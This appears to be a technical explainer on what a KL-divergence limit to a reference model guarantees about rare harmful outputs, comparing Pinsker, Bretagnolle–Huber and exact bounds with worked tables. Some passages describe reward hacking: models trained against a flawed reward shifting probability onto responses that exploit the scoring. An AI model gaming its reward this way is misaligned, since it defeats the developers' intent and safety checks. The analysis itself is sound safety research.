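# What a KL-divergence limit to a reference model guarantees about rare harmful outputs

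## What is a KL anchor, and what is it hoped to guarantee?

A KL anchor limits how far a language model may move, during further training, from an earlier version of itself. Developers freeze the earlier version, called the reference model, and measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory. Most developers adopted anchors to keep training stable and to stop the model from exploiting flaws in its reward. An anchor also seems useful for safety. If the reference model has passed its safety tests and the updated model stays close to it, the updated model ought to be about as safe. Whether this holds for rare harms depends on what KL divergence measures.

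### Models, outputs and harmful events

A language model takes a prompt and writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one at random according to these probabilities. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of the drawn tokens. Mathematically, a model is therefore a map from a prompt to a probability distribution over complete responses. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a numerical reward, call this map a policy.

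For a fixed prompt, P is the reference model's distribution over outputs and Q is the updated model's. A harmful event A is a set of outputs, such as every response that contains working instructions for a nerve agent, or every sequence of commands that deletes a user's backups. Its probability under the reference model, p, is the sum of P(y) over all outputs y in A, and q is the same sum for Q. For an agent that acts and observes over many steps, the history of the interaction replaces the single response. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) defines an event as a set of histories, for example those after which the next action will probably send an email to the White House.

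The harmful outputs that matter here are rare under P, because a developer who saw common ones in testing would have dealt with them before release. A model with a harm rate of one in a million still produces about a thousand harmful outputs in a billion responses, and an update that multiplies the rate by a hundred raises that to a hundred thousand.

### Likelihood ratio, KL divergence and total variation

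The likelihood ratio of an output is Q(y)/P(y), the updated model's probability of that output divided by the reference model's. A ratio of 100 means that training has made the output a hundred times likelier. KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over outputs drawn from Q:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) · ln[Q(y)/P(y)], summed over all outputs y.

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Cohen and colleagues interpret KL(Q‖P) as the average amount of evidence that a text written by Q gives that Q, rather than P, wrote it. Ten nats of evidence multiply the odds in favor of Q by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

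A toy case with three possible responses shows the arithmetic.

| Response | P | Q | Likelihood ratio Q/P | Term in KL(Q‖P) | Term in KL(P‖Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful answer | 0.800 | 0.800 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0.199 | 0.100 | 0.50 | −0.069 | 0.137 |
| Harmful answer | 0.001 | 0.100 | 100 | 0.461 | −0.005 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | 0.392 nats | 0.132 nats |

The two directions differ because they average the log ratio over different models' outputs. KL(Q‖P) weights the harmful answer's log ratio by 0.1, its probability under Q. KL(P‖Q) weights it by only 0.001, its probability under P, so the hundredfold rise has little effect and most of the 0.132 nats comes from the drop in refusals.

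Anchors almost always use KL(Q‖P), often called the reverse KL, because it can be estimated from the samples a trainer already draws from the model during training. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the other direction is hard to estimate from those samples. Nathan Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* gives the standard estimate. The updated model generates a response, it and the reference model both score the same tokens, and the difference between their summed log-probabilities is a single-sample estimate of the divergence.

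Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Swapping the two distributions doesn't change it. In the toy case, the largest difference is for the event "harmful answer", whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.1, so the total variation distance is 0.099. The likelihood ratio for the same change is 100, because it divides the probabilities instead of subtracting them.

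### Penalty, budget, generation rule

Developers can impose an anchor in three ways, and the choice affects what anyone can later prove about the model.

The usual way is a penalty. The trainer subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the average reward and maximises the result:

average reward under Q − β · KL(Q‖P).

The training objective subtracts β times the divergence from the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a token-level implementation in which the trainer computes the penalty for each token from the difference in log-probabilities and usually adds the reward at the end of the response. The ideal solution, which Lambert calls the reward-tilted reference, multiplies each response's reference probability P(y) by exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the reward, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If one response scores a point higher than another,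 its relative odds therefore increase by a factor of e^(1/β), which is 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

With a penalty, the model's final divergence from the reference depends on β, the rewards within reach and the length of training, rather than being fixed in advance. In early work on training language models from human preferences, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues (2019) set a target divergence and used a feedback controller to adjust β by at most 2% per update, raising it when the measured divergence was too high and lowering it when it was too low. Later practice mostly went back to a small constant β. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value for training on tasks with checkable answers, and treats β = 1 as a stress test. These values do not transfer well between training recipes, because some rescale the reward and some average the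 penalty over tokens.

Two results show that a KL penalty may constrain a model only loosely. Cohen and colleagues tried a constant penalty per token, but no strength worked. Once their agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. Huang and colleagues proved a related result about REINFORCE, a basic training algorithm. In the case they constructed, the reference model gives the best response with probability at least one in six. Yet at any penalty strength, every run that ends near the maximum reward first passes through a stage where that response is exponentially unlikely. Their theorem concerns the loss of good outputs and does not address harmful ones, but it counts against the common expectation that a penalised model keeps the reference model's behaviour throughout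 training.

The second form is a constraint. The developer sets a KL budget K for the whole output, in nats, and training maximises reward among models with KL(Q‖P) ≤ K. Cohen and colleagues moved to this form after their trouble with the penalty. In their experiment, a language model plays a teacher and earns reward when a simulated student replies with positive sentiment. Each episode ends when the transcript reaches 256 tokens. Their network takes the budget as an input and by design cannot produce behaviour that exceeds it. They ran it with budgets of 10 and 20 nats per episode. A constraint suits a proof better than a penalty because the developer knows K before training starts, instead of having to measure it afterwards.

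An anchor can also act while the text is being generated. At each token, the software can compare the two models' next-token distributions and pull the updated model's distribution back towards the reference's whenever they differ by more than a threshold. Best-of-N sampling is a cruder rule of this kind. The reference model writes N responses and a scoring function picks the best, so Q is the reference model plus the selection step. A response can be picked only if it is among the N written, so its probability is at most N times its probability under the reference model. The divergence is therefore at most ln N, which is 2.8 nats for 16 responses.

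### From human feedback to reasoning models

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the KL-penalised objective to work on optimal control by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007). Natasha Jaques and colleagues used it to fine-tune sequence generators in 2017, and Ziegler and colleagues applied it to language models in 2019.

The KL penalty became standard with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, and the developer trains a reward model to predict their preferences, then trains the language model to score well on it. The reward model only approximates what people want, so a language model trained against it without a penalty will find responses that score well but read badly. The penalty limits this. The reference is usually the supervised fine-tuned model, which has learned from example responses but has not yet been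 through reinforcement learning. Developers don't choose it on the basis of safety testing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the penalty as protecting that model's fluency and ability to follow instructions.

Much of the training of reasoning models uses rewards that a program can verify, such as those for a correct answer to a mathematics problem or a passing test suite. These are harder to game than a reward model, so many developers concluded that the KL term's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. *Olmo 3* (2025), on an open model family, calls removing the term common practice and reports no over-optimisation or instability as a result. *GLM-5* (2026) drops it to speed up improvement. According to Lambert, the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps a per-token term but varies its strength by subject, and reports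 that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics.

The evidence from *Tmax* (2026), a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, is more mixed. Lambert, one of its developers, says that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. The final recipe sets β to zero and relies on a total variation threshold of 0.1 on individual tokens. That threshold applies to the difference between the model in training and the slightly older copy that generated the training text, so it restrains each update but doesn't limit the total distance from the starting point.

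Other groups keep the penalty but change the reference model during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the KL term can come to dominate the objective in long runs, nearly halting improvement, so it periodically replaces the reference with a recent snapshot of the model in training. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) updates its reference on a fixed schedule. These resets help optimisation, and Huang and colleagues have a theory of why, but after a reset the penalty no longer measures distance from the original model.

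KL terms also have uses other than anchoring. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the final model learns by minimising its divergence from several specialist teachers, which moves it towards new abilities. A KL figure in a recent technical report may therefore measure divergence from a supervised model, an earlier snapshot from the same run or a teacher, and readers need to know which before drawing conclusions about safety.

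Published measurements of the total KL divergence from the reference model are harder to find than values of β. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a divergence from the base model in single-digit nats per trajectory for a search agent trained for 1,000 gradient steps with a KL penalty. The units are somewhat doubtful because the estimator averages over the tokens of each trajectory, and a total would be larger than an average. If the units are correct as reported, the figure is of the same order of magnitude as Cohen's smaller budget.

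### The hoped-for guarantee

Cohen and colleagues write that under KL regularisation, very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the base policy (their name for the reference model) "remain very unlikely". Their reason is that if the updated model often takes an action that the reference model almost never takes, the log ratio for that action is large, which makes the KL divergence large. Some other measures of distance may barely change. They present this as the appeal of the method, but most of their paper argues that it fails when the reference model is only an imitation of the people one trusts.

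A finite KL budget guarantees that an outcome with probability zero under P keeps probability zero, because any model that gives it a positive probability has an infinite divergence from P. However, language models usually give every token some probability at every step, so the probability of a whole harmful response may be extremely small without being zero. A developer therefore needs to know how large q can be, given p and K. If p is one in a million, a useful bound would keep q within a small multiple of that. A bound of 20% could be correct but too weak to be useful, which mathematicians call vacuous.

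The limit K matters most for systems that keep learning after they are tested. To be 95% confident that a harm rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million independent responses without a single failure, and a person or program has to judge each one. The next update produces a different model, to which the result does not automatically apply, so a developer who updates every week would have to repeat the whole test every week. Estimating the divergence takes far less work, because it requires only a second scoring pass over text that the model has already written. If a small K were enough to extend the old result to the new model, the developer could test once and let the system keep learning as long as its divergence stayed within K.

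## Why does Pinsker's inequality say nothing about rare harms?

The standard way to turn a KL budget into a limit on the probability of an event is Pinsker's inequality. For any two distributions, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. Since total variation distance is the largest change in the probability of any event, the probability of the harmful event A cannot rise by more than this amount:

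q ≤ p + √(K/2).

Researchers use the inequality to reason about the safety of updated models. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) describes a training method that limits changes in the activations of selected circuits. Its safety theorem uses Pinsker's inequality to show that the average probability of refusing a harmful request changes by at most a constant times √ε, where ε is the limit on the anchoring loss. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) applies the inequality to a model's unsafe rate, the fraction of its responses that an automated judge marks as unsafe. Both results are correct, but neither is useful for a harm that occurs once in a million responses.

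### Where the square root comes from

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, give a full proof for language-model outputs. Applied to the harmful event, it has two steps.

The first step sorts all outputs into two groups, harmful and harmless. Sorting can only lower the divergence, because it ignores any differences within a group. What remains is the divergence between two weighted coins:

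kl(q, p) = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

This quantity is therefore at most K.

The second step holds p fixed and varies q. When q equals p, the two-outcome divergence and its slope are both zero. Its curvature (the second derivative in q) is 1/[q(1 − q)], which is at least 4 because q(1 − q) is never more than 1/4. The divergence is therefore at least 2(q − p)². So 2(q − p)² ≤ K, and rearranging gives Pinsker's inequality.

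The proof becomes weak for rare events when it replaces the true curvature with 4. This loses nothing at a probability of one half, where the curvature is exactly 4, but at a probability of one in a million the curvature is about a million.

### The numbers for a one-in-a-million harm

| KL budget K (nats) | Pinsker's limit on q when p is one in a million | Limit divided by p |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0002% | 2 |
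| 0.001 | 2.2% | 22,000 |
| 0.01 | 7.1% | 71,000 |
| 0.1 | 22.4% | 224,000 |
| 1 | 70.7% | 707,000 |
| 2 or more | no limit | |

A KL limit of 0.1 nats for a whole response is strict, a hundredth of the smaller limit that Cohen and colleagues used. But Pinsker's inequality still allows up to about 224 million harmful outputs in a billion responses, when the reference model would produce a thousand.

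A developer could instead choose an acceptable added risk and calculate the KL limit it requires. For Pinsker's inequality to guarantee an added risk of at most one in a million, K must be at most 2 × (10⁻⁶)², or 2 × 10⁻¹² nats. No real training run could stay within that limit, and ordinary numerical error alone would probably exceed it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the software that generates text and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities because they use different numerical formats and orders of operations. If such differences shift each token's probability by one part in a thousand, the divergence is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ nats per token, so a single token would exceed the limit by a factor of 250,000.

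With a budget of 0.1 nats, a model can't raise the probability of an event from one in a million to the 22% that Pinsker's inequality allows, because that takes at least 2.6 nats, more than 25 times the budget. Solving kl(q, p) ≤ K directly for q therefore gives a tighter limit. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) likewise explains that, for estimating error rates near zero, the two-outcome divergence gives a much tighter limit than Pinsker's inequality, which is a simplification of it.

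### An additive limit for a relative question

The amount that Pinsker's inequality adds to p depends only on K. With K = 0.1, it is 22 percentage points, however likely the event is under the reference model. The bound therefore allows an event that starts at 50% to grow by a factor of less than 1.5, but one that starts at one in a million to grow by a factor of 224,000. A developer who worries about rare harms needs a relative limit, such as "q is at most three times p". An additive limit is only as good as that when the amount it adds is about as small as p.

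A better constant helps a little. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, give a short proof of a refinement that Ordentlich and Weinberger published in 2005. It replaces the factor 2 in 2(q − p)² with

ln[(1 − p)/p] / (1 − 2p).

This factor equals 2 when p is one half and grows roughly like ln(1/p) as p shrinks. When p is one in a million, the factor is 13.8, which lowers the limit at K = 0.1 from 22.4% to 8.5%. The new limit is still 85,000 times p. Gerchinovitz and colleagues prove that no larger factor works for every q, so a bound on the squared difference can't be tightened further.

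Pinsker's inequality is also close to the best possible bound on total variation distance. *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of L₁ balls* (2012) studies the smallest KL divergence compatible with a given total variation distance. For a "balanced" distribution, which has an event with probability one half or events with probabilities arbitrarily close to it, this minimum matches Pinsker's formula up to a correction that is negligible at small distances. A language model can write an enormous number of responses, and unless one response takes most of the probability, some set of them will have a total probability very near one half. When K is small, the probability of such a set can change by almost the full √(K/2). Total variation distance is the largest change in probability over all events, so a bound on it must cover these sets, which makes it larger than any change possible in the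 probability of a rare harm.

Li and colleagues, who use Pinsker's inequality to bound training error over long outputs, observe that the inequality is tight when two distributions differ evenly across the vocabulary and loose when the difference is concentrated on a few tokens. If one rare harmful output becomes much more likely, the difference is concentrated, so the inequality is loose.

### Where the inequality works

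For events near 50%, Pinsker's inequality is almost exact. If p is 50% and K is 0.02, it limits q to 60%, and the true maximum is 59.97%. It is also useful for less common events. If p is 20% and K is 0.001, the limit is 22.2%, and the true maximum is 21.8%. Limits like these can help a developer judge whether an update could have changed a model's accuracy or its refusal rate on borderline requests.

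Lee and colleagues fine-tune a model on its own responses after a safety filter has removed the unsafe ones, and they use Pinsker's inequality to help limit how far the average score on harmless prompts can move. For unsafe responses they derive a separate bound. The model learns to match a target distribution that contains only responses the filter accepts. If the divergence from the target to the trained model is δ, the trained model's probability of giving a response that the filter would reject is at most 1 − e^(−δ). For δ = 0.01 this is 1.0%, whereas Pinsker's inequality gives 7.1%. The comparison doesn't carry over directly to a KL anchor, because here the divergence is an average over the target's responses instead of the trained model's, and the target's probability of a rejected response is exactly zero.

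The experiment by Latif and colleagues shows what a useful Pinsker bound would look like and how easy it is to misapply one. They trained a small reasoning model to be safer, using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The logged divergence averaged less than about 0.0019 nats. If that were the divergence for a whole response, Pinsker's inequality would limit the change in the unsafe rate to 3.1 percentage points. That limit would be informative, because the starting model's unsafe rate on the test prompts was 15.4%. The measured rate after training was almost the same, at 15.3%.

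However, the logged figure is an average per token, and the responses were more than 700 tokens long, so the divergence for a whole response could be far larger. Latif and colleagues also point out that every training prompt included a safety instruction, which they removed for the test. The penalty measured divergence only with the instruction present, so the logged values put no limit on the change in ordinary chat.

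### The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality

Pinsker's inequality becomes vacuous at 2 nats, because no probability can rise by more than 1. The usual replacement for larger divergences is the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) states as

total variation distance ≤ √(1 − e^(−K)).

The right-hand side stays below 1 no matter how large K is. This is useful in statistics, where a proof may only need to show that two distributions overlap a little, so that no test can tell them apart with certainty.

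The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality doesn't help with rare harms either, because it bounds the difference q − p, as Pinsker's does. If the reference model's probability of harm, p, is one in a million, the limit on the new model's probability, q, is 93% at 2 nats and 99.998% at 10 nats. At 0.1 nats it is 31%, which is looser than Pinsker's 22%. For a small KL budget K, the bound on the difference is close to √K, so keeping the added risk below one in a million would take a budget of about 10⁻¹² nats, half of what Pinsker's inequality allows.

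### What total variation leaves out

Both inequalities replace a KL limit with a total variation limit, which discards the property that made KL attractive for safety. The table shows the KL divergence that results from raising one output's probability by ten percentage points and reducing all other probabilities in proportion.

| Probability under P | Probability under Q | Total variation distance | KL(Q‖P) in nats |
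|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 0.1 | 0.020 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.1 | 0.044 |
| one in a million | 10% | 0.1 | 1.06 |
| one in a trillion | 10% | 0.1 | 2.44 |
| 0 | 10% | 0.1 | infinite |

Moving ten percentage points of probability to an output adds the same amount to total variation whichever output it is, but it adds more to KL the rarer that output was under the reference model. Pinsker's inequality gives the same lower bound of 0.02 nats for every row, which is accurate for the first row and far too low for the last three. Total variation alone can't recover this difference. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) notes that Pinsker's inequality has no reverse form, so a small total variation distance doesn't imply a small KL divergence.

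In Theorem 2, Cohen and colleagues consider a model that maximises expected reward under a fixed limit placed directly on its total variation distance from the reference. They prove that if this model takes an action with a higher probability than the reference does, no other action at that point leads to a higher expected reward.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best model within the limit raised the probability of an action with less than the best expected reward. We can then move a small probability ε from a sequence that begins with this action and gained probability to a sequence of optimal actions. Removing ε from the first sequence lowers the total variation distance by ε, and adding it to the second raises the distance by at most ε. The new model is still within the limit and has a higher expected reward, so the model we started with was not the best.

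The theorem holds even if the reference model is perfectly trustworthy. Suppose the limit on total variation is 0.1 and one response gets the highest reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The optimiser then moves up to ten percentage points of probability onto that response, even if the reference model would never write it. Under a KL penalty, by contrast, a response that is rarer under the reference model needs a larger reward advantage to become common.

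The change the theorem describes is harmful only if the highest-scoring behaviour is harmful. Cohen and colleagues are concerned with that case, which an anchor is supposed to guard against. The theorem also assumes a limit on the distance from a fixed reference over the whole interaction, so it doesn't apply directly to the Tmax recipe, whose total variation threshold limits only individual updates.

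When a developer trains a model with a KL budget and then applies Pinsker's inequality, the budget still limits the model, but the proof uses only total variation. With K = 0.1, the proof cannot rule out a model that gives 22% probability to a single harmful response that the reference model writes once in a million times, even though the KL budget does rule it out.

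## What is the tightest limit on a rare harm that a KL budget gives?

Only the second step in the proof of Pinsker's inequality makes it too loose for rare harms. That step replaces the divergence between two weighted coins with a simpler and much smaller quantity. Without it, the proof gives the tightest limit on q possible from KL alone. For a one-in-a-million harm and a budget of 0.1 nats, the limit falls from Pinsker's 22% to 1.2%, which is still about 12,000 times the reference model's rate.

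### The exact limit

The step that remains, sorting outputs into harmful and harmless, is an instance of the data-processing inequality: no way of summarising an output can increase the divergence between two distributions. The divergence between the two models' coins is therefore at most K:

kl(q, p) = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] ≤ K.

For a fixed p, the left-hand side is zero when q equals p and rises steadily to ln(1/p) as q increases to 1. The limit is the value of q at which the left-hand side equals K. If K is ln(1/p) or more, the budget allows the harm to become certain. Gerchinovitz and colleagues define the limit in the same way and call it "unreadable", since no simple formula expresses it. A computer can find it quickly by trying values of q, lowering q when the divergence is above K and raising it when the divergence is below K.

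An identity gives the size of what the sorting ignores, which is any change in the mix of outputs within each group:

KL(Q‖P) = kl(q, p) + q · D₁ + (1 − q) · D₀.

D₁ is the divergence between the two models' distributions over harmful outputs, after rescaling each model's probabilities within A to sum to 1. D₀ is the same quantity for the harmless outputs. Neither can be negative, which proves the inequality above.

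In the toy case with three responses, the harmful answer rose from 0.1% to 10%, and the total divergence was 0.392 nats. The divergence between the two coins is 0.367 nats. The other 0.025 comes from the harmless responses, because refusals became half as likely while the probability of helpful answers didn't change. A model that kept the relative proportions of the harmless responses unchanged could have raised the harmful answer to 10.5% at the same total divergence.

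### A model that reaches the limit

The limit can't be lowered, because some model reaches it. For any q above p, we can build a model from the reference model by multiplying the probability of every harmful output by q/p and that of every harmless output by (1 − q)/(1 − p). The harmful probabilities then sum to q and the harmless ones to 1 − q, so the result is a proper distribution. Outputs within each group keep the reference model's proportions, so D₁ and D₀ are both zero and the whole divergence is kl(q, p). When q is the limit for a budget of K nats, the divergence is exactly K.

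When p is one in a million and K is 0.1, the model makes every harmful output about 11,900 times as likely and every harmless output 1.2% less likely. Because all harmless outputs become less likely by the same proportion, someone who read only those could not tell the model from the reference model.

Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026) reach the same conclusion by a different argument in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure*. KL divergence equals the largest value of a certain expression over all functions of the output. If the function may depend only on whether the output is in A, the largest value is the divergence between the two coins. They conclude that the reduction to coins is the best possible method for bounding the probability of a single event.

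The worst-case model is the reward-tilted reference for a reward that is a fixed positive amount for every harmful output and zero for all others. Ideal training on that reward with a KL penalty would therefore produce exactly this model.

At q = 1 the model writes only harmful outputs, with the same relative probabilities as in the reference model, and the divergence is ln(1/p). Lee and colleagues use the same formula for preventing harm. They prove that restricting a model to responses that a safety filter accepts requires a divergence of at least the negative logarithm of the reference model's acceptance probability. For a one-in-a-million harm, removing the harmful outputs requires a divergence of about a millionth of a nat, while making them certain requires 13.8 nats.

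Probabilists often use the formula in reverse, to prove that an event is not too rare. In the method, which *Upper tails for arithmetic progressions revisited* (2024) calls the tilting argument, one constructs a second distribution under which the event is certain and computes its divergence K from the first. The event's original probability is then at least e^(−K). *Information-Theoretic Applications of the Logarithmic Probability Comparison Bound* (Atar and Merhav, 2014) explains that KL suits this task when the event is reasonably likely under the second distribution. It uses a stronger divergence when the event is rare under both, which is the situation of a developer who wants a rare harm to stay rare.

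### How much harm each budget allows

The table gives the largest possible q for several budgets and for harms of different rarity under the reference model.

| KL budget K (nats) | p = one in a thousand | p = one in a million | p = one in a billion | p = one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.82% | 0.16% | 0.079% | 0.052% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.68% | 0.47% |
| 1 | 22% | 9.5% | 5.9% | 4.3% |
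| 10 | 100% | 76% | 52% | 39% |
| 13.8 | 100% | 100% | 70% | 53% |

Cohen and colleagues tested budgets of 10 and 20 nats per episode. With 10 nats, an event that has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model can happen in up to 76% of episodes. With 20 nats, any event likelier than about two in a billion under the reference model can happen in every episode. A budget of 0.01 nats limits a one-in-a-million harm to 0.16%, or about 1.6 million harmful outputs in a billion responses, where the reference model would produce a thousand.

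These figures describe the worst model within the budget, and a particular model may be much safer. For example, best-of-16 sampling has a divergence of at most 2.8 nats, and that bound alone doesn't rule out a rise in a harm's probability from one in a million to 24%. Knowing how the outputs are selected gives a stronger guarantee, because best-of-16 sampling can't multiply any output's probability by more than 16.

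### Why rarity helps so little

A one-in-a-trillion harm is a million times rarer than a one-in-a-million harm, but in each row of the table its limit is only about two to three times lower. A simpler formula explains this. The two-coin divergence can be written as

kl(q, p) = q · ln(1/p) + (1 − q) · ln[1/(1 − p)] − h(q),

where h(q) = −q · ln q − (1 − q) · ln(1 − q) is the entropy of the updated model's coin, a measure of how unpredictable it is. The entropy is never more than ln 2, its value for a fair coin. The middle term is never negative, so dropping it leaves q · ln(1/p) − ln 2 ≤ K, and therefore

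q ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

This limit depends on the harm's rarity only through ln(1/p). When p falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, ln(1/p) doubles from 13.8 to 27.6, so the limit halves.

A lower limit on the worst case confirms that the slow improvement is real. Gerchinovitz and colleagues prove that kl(q, p) is at most q · ln(1/p) whenever q is at least p. A budget of K nats, if it is below ln(1/p), therefore always allows a model with a harm rate of at least K / ln(1/p). An example is a model that behaves like the reference most of the time but writes a harmful output on a random fraction q of occasions. If it did so every time, its KL from the reference would be ln(1/p) nats, or 13.8 for a one-in-a-million harm. If it did so one time in a hundred, the KL would be at most a hundredth of that, 0.138 nats. KL is an average over the updated model's outputs, so a large log ratio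 on a small fraction of outputs adds little to it.

If the reference model's probability of harm is one in a million and the budget is 1 nat, the exact worst-case probability is 9.5%, and the two formulas bound it between 7.2% and 12.3%. For the worst case to be 1% at the same budget, the reference model's probability of harm would have to be about 10⁻⁴⁶, which is too small for any amount of testing to establish.

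The simple formula works best for large budgets. At K = 0, it still allows a one-in-a-million harm to reach a probability of 5% (ln 2 / ln(1/p)), although a model with zero divergence has not changed. Below about 0.005 nats, it is looser than Pinsker's inequality. For small budgets, *Learning Communities in the Presence of Errors* (2015) gives an alternative that, converted to nats, limits q to the larger of 2K / ln(2/p) and e · √(2p). With p at one in a million, this limit is 1.4% at 0.1 nats and 0.38% at 0.01 nats, while the exact limits are 1.2% and 0.16%.

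A more flexible formula recovers the exact answer. Liu, Fan and Gündüz show that, for every positive number c,

q ≤ [K + ln(1 + p(e^c − 1))] / c.

Setting c to ln(1/p) gives the simple formula, except with ln(2 − p) in place of ln 2. Choosing c to minimize the right-hand side gives the exact limit. For p at one in a million and K at 0.1, this c is about 9.4.

The same logarithm appears in the study of extreme events. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, consider problems such as estimating the wind speed that a skyscraper will face once in a thousand years. They fit a statistical model, then look for the largest probability that any distribution within a given KL divergence of it assigns to an extreme value. However small the allowed divergence, some distribution within it gives extreme values a probability that shrinks only like 1/[ln(1/p)]²,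 where p is their probability under the fitted model. The logarithm is squared because a single distribution must raise the probability of extremes at every level within one budget. For commonly used fitted models, the allowed set typically includes distributions with an infinite mean or variance. They warn that KL can give pessimistic estimates, and they prefer stronger divergences. For a language model, this means that one small budget can allow large relative increases in the probability of many harms at once, including much rarer ones.

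### The budget for a chosen multiple

A developer can also start from the acceptable harm and work out the budget. Suppose q may be at most c times p. *Tight Sample Bounds for Renyi and Min-Entropy Estimation* (2026) proves a convenient inequality: kl(q, p) is at least q · ln(q/p) − (q − p). Substituting q = cp gives

kl(cp, p) ≥ p · (c ln c − c + 1).

If the budget is no larger than the right-hand side, q can't exceed cp. When cp is small, the two sides are nearly equal, so the developer loses almost nothing by using the simpler expression.

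| Acceptable multiple of p | Budget for a one-in-a-million harm (nats per output) |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2.72 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 | 0.0059 |
| 10,000 | 0.082 |

The budget is proportional to p, so a harm a thousand times rarer needs a budget a thousand times smaller. The third row shows that a budget equal to p limits the harm to e (about 2.7) times its original rate.

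To guarantee that the harm's probability at most doubles, the KL divergence for a whole output must stay below about 4 × 10⁻⁷ nats. This limit is roughly 200,000 times looser than the one from Pinsker's inequality, but it still can't be met in practice, because the numerical mismatch between generation and training software can add about 5 × 10⁻⁷ nats on a single token.

Engineers who design control systems face the same calculation. *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems* (Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia, 2024) calculates how rare a failure must be under an assumed distribution for its true probability to stay below a target. In the paper's example, the true distribution is one of 25 bell curves with different means and widths, and the smallest KL budget that covers them all is 0.19 nats. For a target of 1%, the exact formula permits a failure rate of about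 two in a hundred billion under the assumed distribution. The paper's table rounds this to zero, and it is too small to be useful as a design rule. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) gives a general expression for the permitted rate, which a computer can evaluate with a one-dimensional search.

When the budget K is very small, the largest relative increase in harm is about √(2K/p), because the two-coin divergence near q = p is approximately (q − p)²/(2p). Dividing the budget by 100 divides this increase only by 10. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, find the same dependence on 1/√p when studying how small changes in a model's parameters affect a rare event. The standard bound on the relative change uses Fisher information, which describes KL divergence for very small parameter changes. They call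 this bound "rather useless" for rare events because, for a one-in-a-million event, it contains a factor of 1,000, although they would expect the relative change itself to be of ordinary size.

### What the direction of the divergence changes

All the limits so far assume a budget for KL(Q‖P), which averages over the updated model's outputs. If the budget applies to KL(P‖Q) instead, the two coins swap places:

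p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ K.

When p is tiny, the first term almost vanishes and the second is close to −ln(1 − q). The limit is then about

q ≤ 1 − e^(−K),

which doesn't depend on p.

| KL budget K (nats) | Limit on q if KL(Q‖P) ≤ K | Limit on q if KL(P‖Q) ≤ K |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10 | 76% | 99.995% |

Both columns assume a one-in-a-million harm. At 0.1 nats the limits differ by a factor of eight, so readers can't interpret a published KL figure unless they know which direction of the divergence it measures.

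KL(P‖Q) is an average over the reference model's outputs, almost none of which are harmful, so new harm raises it almost entirely by lowering the probability of harmless outputs. If a model moves 9.5% of its probability to a harmful response and reduces everything else in proportion, each harmless output becomes 9.5% less likely, and the KL is about 0.1 nats. The KL is about the same whether the reference model produced the harmful response once in a thousand times or never.

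The difference is greatest for an event to which the reference model P gives zero probability. Any finite budget for KL(Q‖P) keeps that probability at zero, as the review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) also notes, but a budget of 0.1 nats for KL(P‖Q) lets it rise to 9.5%. Lee and colleagues' formula for rejected responses, 1 − e^(−δ), is an example of the second case because their target distribution gives those responses zero probability.

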